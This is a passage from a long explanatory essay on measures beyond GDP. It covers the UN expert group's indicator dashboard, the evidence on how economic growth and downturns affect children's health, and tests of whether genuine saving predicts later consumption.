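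Unlike GDP, this index covers life from birth, so a high infant death rate lowers the score. But Jones and Klenow assume that each household divides its spending equally among its members, which would give $7,750 to each person in the earlier family of four that spent $31,000. The index also treats all time outside paid work as leisure. If the dentist from the earlier table stays at home with a child, the parent's free time raises the score and the lost consumption lowers it, but the score leaves out whatever the child gains from the parent's care. Jones and Klenow also apply the same preferences to everyone, so the 10 points for French leisure assume that French people value an hour off as the model's American does.

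### What the index leaves out about the future

The score combines one year's consumption, working hours and death rates, and assumes that consumption will grow at the same rate everywhere. In *Appendix for “Beyond GDP?”*, Jones and Klenow (2016) acknowledge that it omits the natural environment and people's concern for their descendants. It also leaves out stocks of machines and skills, which they suggest a complementary measure could value.

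A country that saves for its children therefore gets a lower score. In the earlier two-country example, Country A consumes 80 to Country B's 100. If they were otherwise alike, A's score would be 80 percent of B's, although A's grandchildren will live better. Microeconomic Insights reports that Singapore's income was 117 percent of the American level but its score was 57 percent, partly because less than half of its GDP went to consumption. Norway's score is also low relative to its income, because it saves much of its oil revenue, in line with Hartwick's rule.

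Jones and Klenow can reply that investment raises the score later, when the extra output is consumed. That is true unless a country invests so much that maintaining its capital uses up the extra output. But they also found that most differences in the share of GDP that countries consume last for decades, so some high-saving countries may never consume a larger share of their output. Their index is fair to the people alive in the year it covers, but measuring what those people will leave behind requires separate figures.

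### The United Nations expert group's 31 indicators

The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP has tried to provide both sets. In 2024 the UN's member states asked for a limited number of indicators that every country could use, and in May 2025 the Secretary-General appointed 14 experts, including Stiglitz. Their report, *Counting What Counts*, came out in May 2026. Kaushik Basu, a co-chair, said in the United Nations' *Secretary-General's High-Level Expert Group sets out a set of indicators* (2026) that moving beyond GDP does not mean giving up economic growth.

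The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP proposes a four-part dashboard of indicators. Five indicators, including greenhouse gas emissions, cover its foundational principles of peace, human rights and respect for the planet. Fourteen cover current well-being, from disposable income and homicides to loneliness and life satisfaction. Six cover equity, including the wealth share of the richest 1 percent. The last six cover sustainability and resilience, with what a society passes on divided into five kinds of capital.

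Two of the indicators of current well-being directly concern children. The table lists them above the six indicators for capital, with the data that existed in early 2026.

| Subject | Indicator | Data in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Infant health | Share of babies with low birthweight | 80% of countries; latest year 2020 |
| Learning | Share of children and young people with minimum proficiency in reading and mathematics | 72% of countries; latest year 2023 |
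| Produced capital | Net stock of buildings, machines and other produced assets | The group noted no gap |
| Human capital | Share of young people not in work, education or training | About 50% of countries |
| Human capital | Years of life lost to deaths before age 75 | About 40 to 50 countries |
| Social capital | Share of people who say most people can be trusted | 56% of countries; latest year 2022 |
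| Institutional capital | Share of people with confidence in the civil service | 56% of countries; latest year 2022 |
| Natural capital | Land, water, soil, minerals and other environmental assets | About 44% of countries |

Only the indicators for produced and natural capital measure stocks. Readers have to guess at the other stocks from indirect signs. If seven-year-olds began to read worse this year, the human capital indicators would not change until those children left school and looked for work. The decline would appear under current well-being, where readers might not see it as a loss to the future. The group itself wants better indicators, and asks the UN, the World Bank and outside experts to agree on methods for a full account of national wealth that can be used worldwide within five to ten years. It keeps emissions and biodiversity separate from the capital indicators so that gains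 in other assets can't hide the loss of nature.

### Why the group has no headline index

Suppose next year fewer babies have low birthweight, but more young people are out of work. A reader can't tell from the dashboard alone whether the country is better off. The expert group concedes this, and thinks that one number, or a few, would attract more attention and make governments easier to hold to account. But its members could not agree on which number.

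Combining indicators means deciding how much of one makes up for how much of another, and the group found no method that everyone accepts. Inequality alone is enough to cause trouble. Economists often combine the well-being *u* of *n* people by the formula

*W* = [(1/*n*) Σ *u*^(1−*ρ*)]^(1/(1−*ρ*))

where *ρ* expresses how much inequality matters. Suppose that half the people in one country have a well-being of 10 and the other half 90, while in another country the halves have 40 and 50. If *ρ* is 0, *W* is simply the average, and the unequal country wins by 50 to 45. If *ρ* is 2, it loses by 18 to 44. Statisticians can calculate both results, but they can't say which value of *ρ* is right.

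Fleurbaey, who advised the group, thinks a pluralist society cannot settle on one index. Utilitarians add up how satisfied people are, while egalitarians look mainly at those who are worst off. Others care about opportunities, or about how much of their earnings people keep. He would give each of these schools its own index, with a dashboard to explain why it rises or falls. He also argues that a dashboard alone doesn't remove the need to set weights. A minister who decides consistently between better schools and cleaner air is already applying them, and may as well state them. Separate indices would reflect the disagreement between the schools, but a government with four official indices could boast about whichever one is rising.

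The group published two options as illustrations. The simpler one adjusts household disposable income per person for inequality, relative to the median country in a base year. The group left the formula open, but one possible version uses the Gini index, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has it all. If a country's income is $20,000 per person and its Gini index is 0.45, compared with 0.35 for the median country, its adjusted income is $20,000 × 0.55/0.65, or about $16,900.

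The broader option then subtracts an amount for poor results in health, the environment or other areas. If life expectancy is five years below the benchmark and people would give up 2 percent of their income for each extra year, the figure falls by another 10 percent, to about $15,200. Giovannini, Benczur and colleagues describe a similar comparison of the European Union and the United States, which adjusts income for length of life and for inequality in both income and lifespan. Neither of the group's options includes a country's assets, so Country B would rank above Country A on both, as it does on Jones and Klenow's index, unless the broader option were extended to cover assets.

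The 2 percent in this example is a weight derived from people's own preferences, and the IMF (2021) published a proposal to derive all the weights of a well-being index this way. Researchers would estimate how much satisfaction people gain from a little more of each component, such as health or security. Experts would no longer choose the weights, which answers the objection that they are arbitrary. This answer is weaker when the index is used to judge the future. People born in 2080 can't state their preferences and small children can't fill in a questionnaire, so the weights would come from today's adults.

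Poverty indicators can be combined without converting them to money, though they still need weights. The Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative, a research centre, recommends measures that count how many things each person lacks. Suppose three children in a class of ten are malnourished and three can't read. A dashboard shows 30 percent for each problem, whether the same three children have both or six children have one each. Counting the problems each child has distinguishes these cases. The expert group included a poverty index of this kind on its dashboard.

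### The negotiations since May 2026

Governments now have to decide what to do with these proposals. UN talks led by Guyana and Spain opened on 7 May. In *Towards A New Compass of Progress*, Tsuyuki-Tomlinson (2026) expected the talks to take years rather than months, and argued that a headline index is critical because so many indicators have competed that none has gained much influence. Some officials had hoped that the experts would propose a single index. IISD reports that at a UN event in July, a speaker from the UN Development Programme suggested one could still develop later. Samans, Ben Rouin and colleagues (2026) had already proposed two headline measures in *Progressing Beyond GDP*.

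The organisers received more than 160 submissions over the summer and in September circulated a paper on the points that had emerged. According to the United Nations (2026), the paper favours a limited set of comparable indicators that each country can adapt. Some want no headline number, some want a few, and others want one composite index. Malaysia has since replaced Guyana as one of the two countries leading the process, and in November the two published a plan that starts with consultations and ends in negotiations on a General Assembly resolution. Mexico has already matched 21 of the 31 indicators to its own data, and the United Kingdom already tracks 59 indicators of well-being.

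### Late data and indicators of the present

The latest figures the group found on underweight births were from 2020, and children born that year were old enough for school by the time it surveyed the data. Several indicators lag by two to four years on average. The biodiversity index stops in 2014. Only 26 percent of countries ask whether people feel safe walking alone after dark, and only 18 percent ask whether they were satisfied with their last experience of public services.

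The group wants more money for surveys to remedy this. Delays matter less for things that change slowly, such as a country's forests, but a two-year wait can harm a policy on newborns, since a minister may leave office before the first results arrive. The shortage of long records is harder to fix. The Gallup World Poll, the group's source for life satisfaction, began only in the mid-2000s and does not interview anyone under 15. Researchers can't yet compare one generation's answers with the lives of the next, so nobody knows how well the answers predict those lives.

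Tyler Cowen also objected that survey answers are hard to interpret because people may get used to what they have. Fleurbaey cites work by Claudia Senik and Alberto Prati, who found that people asked to look back consistently say their lives have improved. When Senik and Prati used these reported improvements instead of current scores, American life satisfaction rose over time much as GDP did. This answers Cowen's objection, but it also gives less reason to use the surveys instead of GDP.

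Most of the 31 indicators describe the present. Only the six for capital, along with emissions and biodiversity, are mainly about later generations. This matters less for today's children, because the dashboard measures their health and reading, which will also affect their lives as adults. For people born in 2080, the dashboard's usefulness depends on the capital indicators, which are among the least developed.

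### Whether such measures change decisions

Publishing a dashboard of well-being measures is easier than making it last or influence policy. Australia's statistical office began one in 2002, with 26 dimensions. The policy institute IDDRI found that political staff used it regularly, although it wasn't designed to evaluate the government. The office stopped publishing it in 2014 to save money. The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP admits that earlier initiatives of this kind had little influence on policy. It thinks that well-being measures last when governments build them into budgets and everyday administration.

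Wales put the idea into law in 2015. The Well-being of Future Generations Act requires ministers, councils and health boards to pursue seven goals, and to meet present needs without making it harder for later generations to meet theirs. Ministers report every year on national indicators, and a Future Generations Commissioner can advise but can't overturn decisions.

The best-known test of the Act was a plan for a £1.4 billion motorway around Newport, across the wetlands of the Gwent Levels, a choice much like Dasgupta's example of the road and the wetland. The commissioner opposed the motorway, and in 2019 the first minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected it because of the cost and the damage to the wetlands. He said he would have rejected it for the damage alone, even if the money had been available. But the planning inspector had recommended building it, although the Act was already in force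 during the inquiry. The Act probably strengthened the case for the wetlands, but a different first minister could have approved the road under the same law.

In 2019 Jacinda Ardern's government in New Zealand presented its first "wellbeing budget". Ministers had to explain how their spending requests would improve people's lives, using a Treasury framework that covered both present well-being and stocks of capital. Child well-being was one of the priorities, and the largest headline item was NZ$1.9 billion for mental health. The framework may have made that package easier to win, but the government might well have spent the money anyway, since it had already ordered an inquiry into mental health, which reported before the budget. After the 2023 election a new government dropped the label, while the statistical office went on publishing GDP every quarter.

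## Whether economic growth improves children's lives

Children in rich countries are healthier and better taught than children in poor ones. But comparing countries at one time does not show that children in any one country do better as its economy grows, or that babies born in a boom do better than babies born in a slump. Testing those claims requires following the same country, over decades for the first and over a few years for the second. Pritchett and Lewis relied on comparisons between countries, but a finance minister who wants to know what another point of growth would do for children needs the evidence over time.

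### Rich countries and poor ones

In *The Changing Relation between Mortality and Level of Economic Development* (1975), the demographer Samuel Preston plotted life expectancy against income per person for countries in the 1900s, the 1930s and the 1960s. In each period, life expectancy rose steeply with income among poor countries and hardly at all among rich ones. Economists call this pattern the Preston curve. It largely concerns children, because deaths in childhood are the main reason life expectancy is so low in the poorest countries.

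The curve also moved upwards, so a country with a given income in the 1960s had a higher life expectancy than a country with the same income in the 1930s. Preston estimated that rising incomes explained only 10 to 25 percent of the world's gain in life expectancy between those two decades. The rest came from advances that helped countries at every income level, such as vaccines and better knowledge of how diseases spread. Rich economies paid for much of the research, so growth in the world as a whole may have done more for children than growth in their own countries.

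Vollmer, Harttgen and colleagues (2014), in *Association between economic growth and early childhood undernutrition*, found a similar pattern in the heights and weights of children under three. Their main measure was stunting, which means that a child is much shorter than healthy children of the same age and sex. (By the World Health Organization's definition, only about 2 in 100 well-nourished children fall below the line.) Across 121 surveys in 36 low- and middle-income countries, GDP per person had a correlation of between −0.58 and −0.80 with the share of undernourished children, depending on the measure. Yet countries with similar incomes could have very different results:

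| Country and survey year | GDP per person | Children under three who were stunted |
|---|---|---|
| Ghana, 2008 | $1,988 | 25.0 percent |
| India, 2005 | $2,415 | 45.1 percent |
| Namibia, 2007 | $4,941 | 29.5 percent |
| Armenia, 2010 | $5,002 | 19.4 percent |
| Jordan, 2009 | $5,102 | 8.7 percent |

India was richer than Ghana but had almost twice the share of stunted children. Namibia and Jordan had nearly the same GDP per person, yet a child in Namibia was more than three times as likely to be stunted.

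### The same country over decades

Healthy people can work more, so a country may be rich because its people are healthy. Pritchett and Summers (1996), in *Wealthier is Healthier*, tried to rule this out by looking at changes in income that child health was unlikely to have caused, such as those that follow a shift in the world prices of a country's exports. They estimated that in developing countries, 1 percent more income lowers infant and child mortality by 0.2 to 0.4 percent in the long run. At that rate, doubling a country's income would reduce infant deaths from, for example, 100 per 1,000 births to between 76 and 87. By their calculation, weak growth in the 1980s accounted for more than half a million child deaths in 1990 alone.

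The evidence on nutrition is more disputed. Vollmer and colleagues compared each of 36 countries with itself between 1990 and 2011, using data on about 460,000 children and allowing for changes that affected all countries in the same year. When GDP per person was 5 percent higher, the odds of stunting were only 0.7 percent lower. In the sample, 356 in every 1,000 children were stunted, and an effect of this size would prevent fewer than two of those cases. Even doubling GDP per person would leave about 333 children stunted.

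They also reported no link between GDP and undernutrition among the poorest fifth of households, but only after adjusting for the mother's schooling and other factors. If growth helps children partly by keeping girls in school, the adjustment removes some of the benefit they set out to measure. Without the adjustment, 5 percent more GDP is associated with 0.5 percent lower odds of stunting in the poorest fifth, which is weak but close to the result for everyone.

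Vollmer and colleagues offer several reasons for the weak link between economic growth and child undernutrition. The extra income may go mostly to the well off, or parents may not spend it on better food. Public services may not improve, and children need clean water, vaccination and antenatal care as well as meals. Sri Lanka, Costa Rica and the Indian state of Kerala reduced undernutrition at low incomes by investing in these services. Vollmer said in Harvard Gazette's *Economic growth no cure for child undernutrition* (2014) that the study did not show economic development to be unimportant in general.

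Two years later, O'Connell and Smith, in *Economic growth is associated with reduced child undernutrition*, analysed the same surveys and found a much stronger link. They objected mainly to the GDP figures. Vollmer's team had used the Penn World Tables, a database for comparing living standards between countries, whose compilers advise researchers to take growth rates from national accounts instead. In the team's data, Nigeria's GDP per person grew by 18.7 percent a year from 2003 to 2008, or 136 percent in total, and Bangladesh's fell between 1996 and 2007, when its national accounts show growth of more than 50 percent. When O'Connell and Smith used national accounts, the estimated effect of growth rose by 79 percent on average.

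They then kept only the first and last survey from each country, because growth over a few years is partly noise. The resulting estimate was more than double the original. Dropping a handful of unusual observations more than tripled it. The correction to the GDP data is convincing, and so is the preference for longer periods. Dropping the unusual cases is harder to defend, because there is no agreed standard for doing it. One of them was Armenia, where the health system collapsed after the Soviet Union broke up and child undernutrition kept worsening while GDP recovered. Armenia is an example of growth failing to reach children, so excluding it removes evidence on the point in dispute.

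Suppose half of a country's young children are stunted, and GDP per person grows by 2.74 percent a year for 15 years, a total increase of 50 percent. The original estimate implies that stunting would fall by about 1.5 percentage points, while O'Connell and Smith's estimates imply a fall of 6 to 10 points. Even if stunting fell by 10 points, 40 percent of young children would still be stunted.

A much larger study, *Economic Growth and Childhood Malnutrition in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Büttner, Heemann and colleagues, 2023), has not settled the question. It used data on 1.14 million children in 58 countries. With 5 percent more GDP per person, the odds of stunting were 0.6 percent lower, but the odds of wasting (being dangerously thin) were 0.7 percent higher. Children were also slightly more likely to have a poor variety of foods. The study took GDP from a later version of the Penn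 World Tables, so O'Connell and Smith's objection may apply to these results too. For India, Subramanyam, Kawachi and colleagues (2011), in *Is Economic Growth Associated with Reduction in Child Undernutrition in India?*, found no strong evidence that recent growth reduced undernutrition.

Büttner and colleagues also looked at which family characteristics were associated with stunting. Having a very short mother had the strongest association, more than doubling the odds. Having a very thin mother raised the odds by 39 percent, having a mother without schooling by 27 percent, and lacking decent sanitation by 11 percent. The link with the mother's height is partly genetic, but a woman's height also depends on how well she ate as a small child. Growth that feeds girls better today may therefore reduce stunting among their children twenty or thirty years later. Surveys a few years apart would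 miss most of that effect, which is another reason to expect short-run studies to understate the effect of growth.

### Downturns in poor countries

The evidence that a fall in GDP harms children in poor countries is stronger than the evidence that a rise helps them. *Aggregate Income Shocks and Infant Mortality* (2011), by Baird, Friedman and Schady, examined 1.7 million births in 59 developing countries and found that infant mortality rises when GDP per person falls in the short term. *Economic conditions and the health of newborns* (2020), by van den Berg, Paul and Reinhold, reports the earlier paper's estimate that a 5 percent fall in GDP per person leads to one or two more infant deaths per 1,000 births. In a country where 100 babies in 1,000 die, Pritchett and Summers's figures imply almost exactly the same increase.

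Girls were at greater risk than boys, which suggests that some families protect their sons first when money is short. An earlier version of the research, *Infant mortality over the business cycle in the developing world* (Baird, Friedman and Schady, 2007), found the link to be especially strong in large contractions. They roughly calculated that such contractions may have caused more than a million additional infant deaths since 1980. During the global financial crisis, Friedman and Schady's *How Many More Infants Are Likely to Die in Africa* projected 30,000 to 50,000 additional infant deaths in sub-Saharan Africa, most of them girls.

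Children who survive a downturn may still suffer from it. Silva, Paixão and colleagues (2025), in *Early life exposure to economic shocks and association with childhood malnutrition*, studied 1.64 million children under five in 68 countries. They used the average income of the tenth of the population to which each child's family probably belonged, rather than national GDP. If that income had fallen in the year of the survey, wasting was 5.4 percent more common and severe wasting 12.7 percent more common. About 11 percent of the children were wasted, so the difference in wasting was roughly 6 children in every 1,000.

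The timing of the fall in income mattered too. Stunting was 6.1 percent more common among children born in a year when income dropped by more than 10 percent. A drop during the first 1,000 days after conception raised the share of children who were both stunted and overweight by 30 percent. These children may have had enough calories but a poor diet. These results probably understate the harm, because the frailest babies may have died before anyone could measure them.

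Half of the children in the sample belonged to a group whose income fell in the survey year. GDP per person can rise in such a year if richer groups gain more than the others lose, so a government that watches only this average would miss many of these falls.

A boom can also harm infants. Van den Berg and colleagues cite a study by Miller and Urdinola, who found that more infants died in Colombia's coffee-growing regions when the world price of coffee was high. Parents earned more but worked longer hours, which left them less time for tasks such as taking a baby to a clinic. GDP includes the extra coffee without subtracting anything for the lost care.

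### Downturns in rich countries

In *Booms, Busts, and Babies' Health* (2004), Dehejia and Lleras-Muney found that babies in the United States were healthier when they were conceived during periods of higher unemployment. They matched birth certificates from 1975 to 1999 with the unemployment rate in the mother's state in the year of conception. For each additional percentage point of unemployment, the share of babies with low birth weight (below 2,500 grams) fell by 0.26 to 0.5 percent. This effect is small, about two or three fewer such babies in every 10,000, but infant mortality also fell.

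Unemployment might improve babies' health if pregnant women have more time for medical appointments and families spend less on cigarettes and alcohol. It might also change which women have babies. Dehejia and Lleras-Muney found that when unemployment was high, Black mothers were better educated on average and White mothers were less educated. To separate these explanations, they compared siblings in California birth records and found that unemployment no longer had a statistically significant effect on birth weight. *Macro economic conditions and infant health*, a study of American births and deaths from 1980 to 2004, found that the link between unemployment and infant health changed over time and was stronger for Black infants than for White ones.

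Other studies have since compared siblings, with conflicting results. Van den Berg and colleagues did so for Sweden between 1992 and 2004. When unemployment was one percentage point higher during pregnancy, about 10 percent fewer babies weighed less than 1,500 grams or died within 28 days, though the estimate is imprecise. The parents' own job losses did not explain the improvement, and the researchers cautiously suggest that cleaner air may have helped.

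In England, however, De Cao, McCormick and Nicodemo (2019), in *Does unemployment worsen babies' health?*, found that between 2003 and 2012 a one-point rise in unemployment increased the number of babies with low birth weight by 1.3 percent and the number of premature babies by 1.4 percent. In the 2022 version of the paper, they reported that babies were healthier during a recession in the most affluent areas but less healthy in average and deprived areas. Lost income, smoking, drinking and late antenatal care explained most of the harm.

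Dettling and Kearney (2023), in *The Cyclicality of Births and Babies' Health, Revisited*, offer an explanation for the American puzzle. Women who are short of money tend to postpone having children when unemployment is high, and their babies are less healthy on average. So babies *conceived* in a slump look healthier, but babies *in the womb* during one are less healthy. According to NBER's summary of the research, *Unemployment Insurance, Birth Rates, and Infant Health* (2023), a one-point rise in unemployment during pregnancy leads to 14 more premature births per 10,000, while the same rise at conception leads to 7 fewer.

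Dettling and Kearney used all American births from 2000 to 2019, so their result is the best current evidence for the United States. It reverses the usual interpretation of the 2004 study. They are also sceptical of comparisons between siblings, because a mother's finances can change between births.

One study estimated that, without unemployment benefits, each additional percentage point of unemployment would lead to 43 more premature births in every 10,000. There would be no increase if benefits replaced about 75 percent of lost pay, which would require an average payment of about $383 a week, $129 more than at present. The same fall in output can therefore harm babies or leave them unaffected, depending on what the government does for families who lose their income. Van den Berg and colleagues explain the contrast between rich and poor countries in a similar way. Rich governments usually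 spend more in a recession, whereas public health spending in poor countries tends to fall, and families there find it harder to borrow.

### Child well-being among rich countries

The richest countries do not always have the best results for children, which suggests that GDP matters less to children in rich countries than in poor ones. UNICEF's Innocenti Report Card *Worlds of Influence* (2020) ranked 38 rich countries by children's mental well-being, physical health and skills. The Netherlands, Denmark and Norway took the top three places. The United States, with one of the highest GDPs per person, came 36th, ahead of only Bulgaria and Chile. Japan came first for physical health but 37th for mental well-being, so an overall rank can also hide large differences between the measures.

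UNICEF's 2023 report card, *Child Poverty in the Midst of Wealth*, found that 28 percent of Spanish children lived in poverty but only 10 percent of Slovenian children, although the two countries had similar national incomes. UNICEF counts children as poor if their household has less than 60 percent of the country's median income, so the weak link between child poverty and GDP comes partly from the definition. If every family's income doubled, the poverty rate would stay the same. The figures are good evidence about how income is distributed, but they can't show that growth does nothing for poor children in rich countries.

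Test scores have recently moved in the opposite direction from GDP. In the OECD's PISA tests of fifteen-year-olds, the average mathematics score fell by almost 15 points between 2018 and 2022, which the OECD equates to about three quarters of a year of learning. Over the same period, real GDP rose in most member countries. School closures during the pandemic explain part of the fall in scores, though scores in some countries had been declining for years. The lost learning may reduce GDP when these pupils are adults, but it did not affect GDP in 2022.

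### What spending on children returns

Hendren and Sprung-Keyser (2020), in *A Unified Welfare Analysis of Government Policies*, compared 133 changes in American policy over half a century, including health insurance, schooling, cash benefits and tax cuts. They divided each policy's value to its recipients by its net cost to the government. The net cost includes later effects on the budget, such as higher tax payments.

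Suppose a preschool programme costs $10,000 per child and raises the child's lifetime earnings by $30,000 in present value. If the government collects 20 percent of that increase in tax, it recovers $6,000, and its net cost is $4,000. The child keeps the other $24,000, so each dollar of net cost produces $6 of benefit. If the additional tax were more than $10,000, the programme would pay for itself.

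Direct spending on the health and education of low-income children had the highest returns, averaging more than $5 for each dollar of net cost, and many of these programmes paid for themselves. Most policies aimed at adults returned between $0.50 and $2. GDP counts state-provided schooling and health care at cost, so it does not reflect this difference in the year of the spending.

These returns are somewhat uncertain, because researchers often observe the children only into early adulthood and have to project their later earnings. A programme that worked well for the neediest children may also do less when a government extends it to others. The returns may depend on the kind of help, too. In an experiment called Baby's First Years, researchers gave 1,000 low-income American mothers of newborns either $333 or $20 a month. Four years later, the children in the two groups did about equally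 well on the main measures of development. The pandemic may have blurred the comparison, because the government was sending money to both groups, but the experiment suggests that the high returns in Hendren and Sprung-Keyser's study may not carry over to cash.

### American child poverty in 2021 and 2022

In 2021 the US Congress raised the child tax credit from $2,000 to $3,600 for each child under six and $3,000 for each older child. It also made the full credit available to parents who earned too little to owe income tax, many of whom had previously received only part of it or none. Families also received stimulus payments. The larger credit expired at the end of the year.

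The Census Bureau's supplemental poverty measure counts tax credits and benefits as income. The table shows it alongside real GDP growth, which is rounded because statisticians have revised the figures several times.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of real GDP | about −2 percent | about 6 percent | about 2.5 percent |
| Children in poverty, supplemental measure | 9.7 percent | 5.2 percent | 12.4 percent |

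In 2021, GDP grew quickly and child poverty fell by almost half. In 2022 the economy grew again, yet the child poverty rate more than doubled, leaving about five million more children poor. The older official poverty measure, which leaves out tax credits, hardly changed, at 15.3 percent in 2021 and 15.0 percent in 2022. Families' earnings had not changed much, so poverty rose mainly because the government paid them less.

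Such payments enter GDP only when families spend them. The larger credit cost roughly $100 billion, less than half a percent of GDP, so even if families had spent all of it on American products, the effect would have been hard to distinguish from the economy's other changes in 2021.

The change in poverty was large, but poverty rates measure family income, not health or learning. The experiment with newborns is a reason not to assume that a year of higher income changes a child's development. Still, a family that could pay its rent in 2021 but not in 2022 was worse off, whether or not the difference later shows up in its children's test scores.

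### Income levels and periods

GDP per person best predicts how well children live in countries where many still die young. Pritchett and Summers's estimates imply that doubling income in a country with 100 infant deaths per 1,000 births prevents 13 to 24 of those deaths. If the same percentages applied in a country with 4 infant deaths per 1,000, doubling income would prevent at most one. Rich countries can still improve children's lives a great deal, as Slovenia's poverty rate and the Dutch and Danish results suggest, but higher average income contributes less there than in poor countries.

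Over several decades, growth in a poor country probably reduces child deaths and undernutrition, though estimates of the effect on undernutrition differ by a factor of four or more. Over a few years, a rise in GDP is poor evidence that children are better off, but a sharp fall is a reason to expect more infant deaths. A government in a poor country could therefore treat a sharp fall in GDP as a warning, even if it never used GDP to measure progress.

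Distribution and public services account for much of the rest. They help explain why Jordan had far fewer stunted children than Namibia at the same income, and why unemployment harms American babies less where benefits are generous. Growth can pay for such services, but governments decide whether to provide them, and some did so while their countries were still poor.

Most of this evidence concerns babies and small children, not the adults they become. Van den Berg and colleagues cite research showing that health at birth affects health and earnings later in life, so a deep slump in a poor country probably lowers living standards for decades after GDP has recovered. No comparable evidence exists for people not yet born, whose prospects depend more on the assets they will inherit.

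## Whether saving and wealth figures predict later living standards

Genuine saving is the change in a country's comprehensive wealth over a year, and in theory it shows whether the people who inherit that wealth will live better or worse. Economists can test this by checking whether people in countries with high genuine saving in 1975, for example, consumed more in the decades that followed.

### How the test works

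According to the theory, a year's genuine saving should equal the sum of all later rises in consumption, each discounted back to that year. Researchers collect figures for many countries or years, pair each saving figure with the discounted rises that followed, and fit a straight line:

later rise in consumption = β₀ + β₁ × genuine saving

The slope β₁ is the rise in later consumption associated with one more dollar of saving, and the intercept β₀ is the expected rise in a country that saved nothing. If the theory and the data are both right, the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1. A slope of 0.3 means that an extra dollar of saving went with only 30 cents of later consumption, and a slope of 0 would mean that the saving figure does not help predict later consumption.

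In theory, genuine saving reflects all future rises in consumption, but tests can cover only the years on record. Country A in the earlier example has genuine saving of 26.7, and its consumption grows by 1 percent a year from 80. At a discount rate of 4 percent, the rises over the next 20 years are worth about 12, and those over the next 100 years about 25. If every country followed such a path exactly, a 20-year test would give a slope a little under a half, and a 100-year test a slope of about 0.95. A slope below 1 over 20 years is therefore only weak evidence against genuine saving. A slope close to 0 would be a more serious failure, as would a finding that ordinary investment predicted just as well.

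### Tests on many countries since 1970

Ferreira and Vincent (2005), in *Genuine Savings*, ran the first test, using World Bank data for 1970 to 2001. They had data on 93 countries for looking ten years ahead and 83 for looking twenty years ahead. They compared four increasingly broad measures: gross investment; investment minus wear and tear; that figure minus the depletion of natural resources; and genuine saving, which also adds spending on education.

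None of the four measures had an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. The slope was always positive and rose as the measure became broader, as the theory predicts, but it fell when education spending was added. Ferreira and Vincent suspected that a year's school budget is a poor measure of how much people's skills grow. The World Bank's figures fitted only the weaker versions of the theory, and only in developing countries. Ferreira and Vincent thought consumption in rich countries grew largely because of technical progress, which genuine saving leaves out.

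*Genuine Savings* also reports that a simple forecasting model, which extends a series from its own past values, predicted better than any of the investment measures. This is awkward for a measure that is supposed to be forward-looking, though extending past trends cannot predict a decline that has not yet begun.

The World Bank's own test, in a 2006 report, covered five 20-year periods between 1976 and 2000. According to *Testing Genuine Savings as a forward-looking indicator of future well-being* (Greasley, Hanley and colleagues, 2014), the Bank could not rule out a slope of 1 for either genuine or gross saving. The test also produced many false signals, such as countries with positive saving whose consumption then fell. On this evidence, subtracting depletion and adding schooling did little to improve the predictions.

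Ferreira, Hamilton and Vincent (2008), in *Comprehensive Wealth and Future Consumption*, found a clearer advantage for saving adjusted for resource depletion. They took saving in 64 developing countries from 1970 to 1982 and followed consumption for twenty years. Neither gross nor net saving had a reliable link with later consumption. The slope became positive only when they subtracted the depletion of natural resources, and even then it was well below 1. They concluded that policymakers can read published saving figures as signals of future consumption "if and only if" the figures include this adjustment. Country B, for example, has gross saving of 20, yet its consumption will fall.

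Ferreira and colleagues also allowed for population growth, which spreads a country's wealth over more people. The adjustment made no significant difference, and they thought economists would need better estimates of capital to settle whether it should.

The World Bank has since revised its data several times, which might have improved the fit. Ganhane and Stage (2024), in *Resource Rents, Genuine Savings and Sustainable Development*, repeated both studies with the revised figures and found very little change. Over twenty years, genuine saving in the 93 countries fitted somewhat better than in the earlier study, but was still far from the prediction. For the 64 developing countries, the broader measures mostly fitted worse than in 2008.

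They did find that the data were consistent with a slope of 1 in two samples, a larger group of countries outside the OECD and sub-Saharan Africa, both with the full measure of genuine saving. Ganhane and Stage warn against making too much of the African result, because the region's economic statistics are poor. Imprecise data also make it harder to rule out any particular slope, including 1.

The weak fit may have causes other than bad data. Some money recorded as investment may have left the country or gone into public projects that politicians chose for their own reasons. In rich countries, people may also take more of their gains in forms other than material consumption, such as longer lives or cleaner air. If so, the test is too narrow, because it does not count these gains as returns on saving.

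None of these studies compared GDP itself with genuine saving as a predictor. The nearest comparisons are with gross investment, which is part of GDP, and with the past trend of consumption. Genuine saving was a better predictor than gross investment in the 2005 and 2008 tests, but the past trend was better than both in 2005.

### Britain over a century

A test that covers only twenty years shows little about the living standards of grandchildren. Britain has usable records for a much longer period, and Greasley and colleagues estimated its genuine saving for every year from 1765 to 2000. They relied heavily on reconstructions by the economic historian Charles Feinstein. Some of the early investment figures are decade averages, which they had to spread over single years.

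British genuine saving rose from less than 2 percent of GDP in the 1760s to a peak of about 9 percent before the First World War. It was negative during both world wars, reached about 14 percent in the 1960s, and then halved as the country extracted its North Sea oil and invested less at home.

The table shows the slopes they found when comparing saving with later consumption per person and with later real wages. Annual consumption figures begin in 1870, and wage figures go back to 1765. The theory predicts a slope of 1 in every case if the period is long enough. "Net investment" covers buildings, machines, inventories and foreign assets. The discount rate is 2.5 percent, roughly what British government bonds paid after inflation over the whole period.

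| What the measure has to predict | Measure | 20 years ahead | 50 years ahead | 100 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption per person | Net investment | 1.46 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| Consumption per person | Genuine saving | 1.14 | 0.20 | 1.04 |
| Consumption per person | Genuine saving plus technical progress | 0.60 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| Real wages | Net investment | 2.32 | 0.37 | 2.39 |
| Real wages | Genuine saving | 1.85 | 0.81 | 2.71 |
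| Real wages | Genuine saving plus technical progress | 0.71 | 1.28 | 1.16 |

For consumption a century ahead, the slope was 0.40 for net investment and 1.04 for genuine saving, close to the predicted value of 1. At 50 years, however, the slope for genuine saving was only 0.20. The intercept was also usually different from 0, so Greasley and colleagues typically rejected the strict version of the theory. They also warn that, at both horizons, saving and later gains in consumption did not move together closely enough to rule out a coincidence between two rising series.

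The discount rate matters greatly over such periods. A gain of £1 in a hundred years is worth about 8 pence today at 2.5 percent a year and about 3 pence at 3.5 percent. When Greasley and colleagues used the higher rate, the slope for real wages a century ahead fell from 2.71 to 1.02. British saving therefore greatly understated the gains to later workers at the lower rate but predicted them almost one for one at the higher rate.

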